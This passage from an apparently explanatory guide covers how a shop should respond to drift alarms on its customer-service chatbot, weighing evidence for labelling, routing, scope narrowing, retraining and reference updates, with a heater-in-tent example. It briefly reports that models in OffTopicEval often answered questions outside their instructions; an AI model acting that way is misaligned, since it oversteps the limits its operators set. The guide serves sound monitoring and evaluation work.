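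For safety investigations, Anthropic lifts Clio's minimums and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Operators could investigate drift alarms similarly, by letting a few people read flagged conversations under strict access rules.

### Choosing a response

The more a response costs or the harder it is to undo, the more evidence it needs:

| Response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Label a sample of answers | an alarm that logging faults and calendar effects don't explain |
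| Extend the evaluation set | a recurring kind of request that the current tests lack, with right answers from someone who knows the subject |
| Route to a person or another model | graded answers showing that the bot does badly and the alternative does better, and a rule that reliably recognises the requests |
| Narrow the bot's scope | evidence that the bot can't answer safely, and a count of the ordinary requests it would also refuse |
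| Retrain | many correct examples, a need that will last, and evidence that cheaper fixes have failed |
| Update the reference | graded answers showing that the bot handles the new messages well |

If the shop's own change caused the problem, undoing it is usually quicker than any of these. The shop should act on less evidence when the subject is dangerous. For example, it should transfer questions about heaters in tents to staff as soon as it notices them, before anyone has graded the answers, because a heater in a tent can start a fire.

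Retraining the bot would make little sense for the camping questions, which may stop when people forget the review. Adding a paragraph about tents to the system prompt would be easier, but the shop should also test the change on ordinary questions. The length limits Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt passed several weeks of internal testing but still made Claude Code worse, and the company now runs a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt. Telling the bot to refuse camping questions may not work reliably, because the models in *OffTopicEval* often answered questions outside their instructions.

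Adding the new messages to the reference data stops the alarms but doesn't fix the bot's answers. The shop's bot gets about 20 camping questions a day and answers 55% of them wrong. Once the reference data includes these questions, the number of flags returns to normal, but the bot still gives about 11 wrong answers a day.

The shop can avoid both this and the repeated alarms by leaving camping questions out of the main count and tracking their number and error rate separately. When it does add messages to the reference, it should keep the original version and record the date and the grades, so that staff can reverse a mistaken addition.
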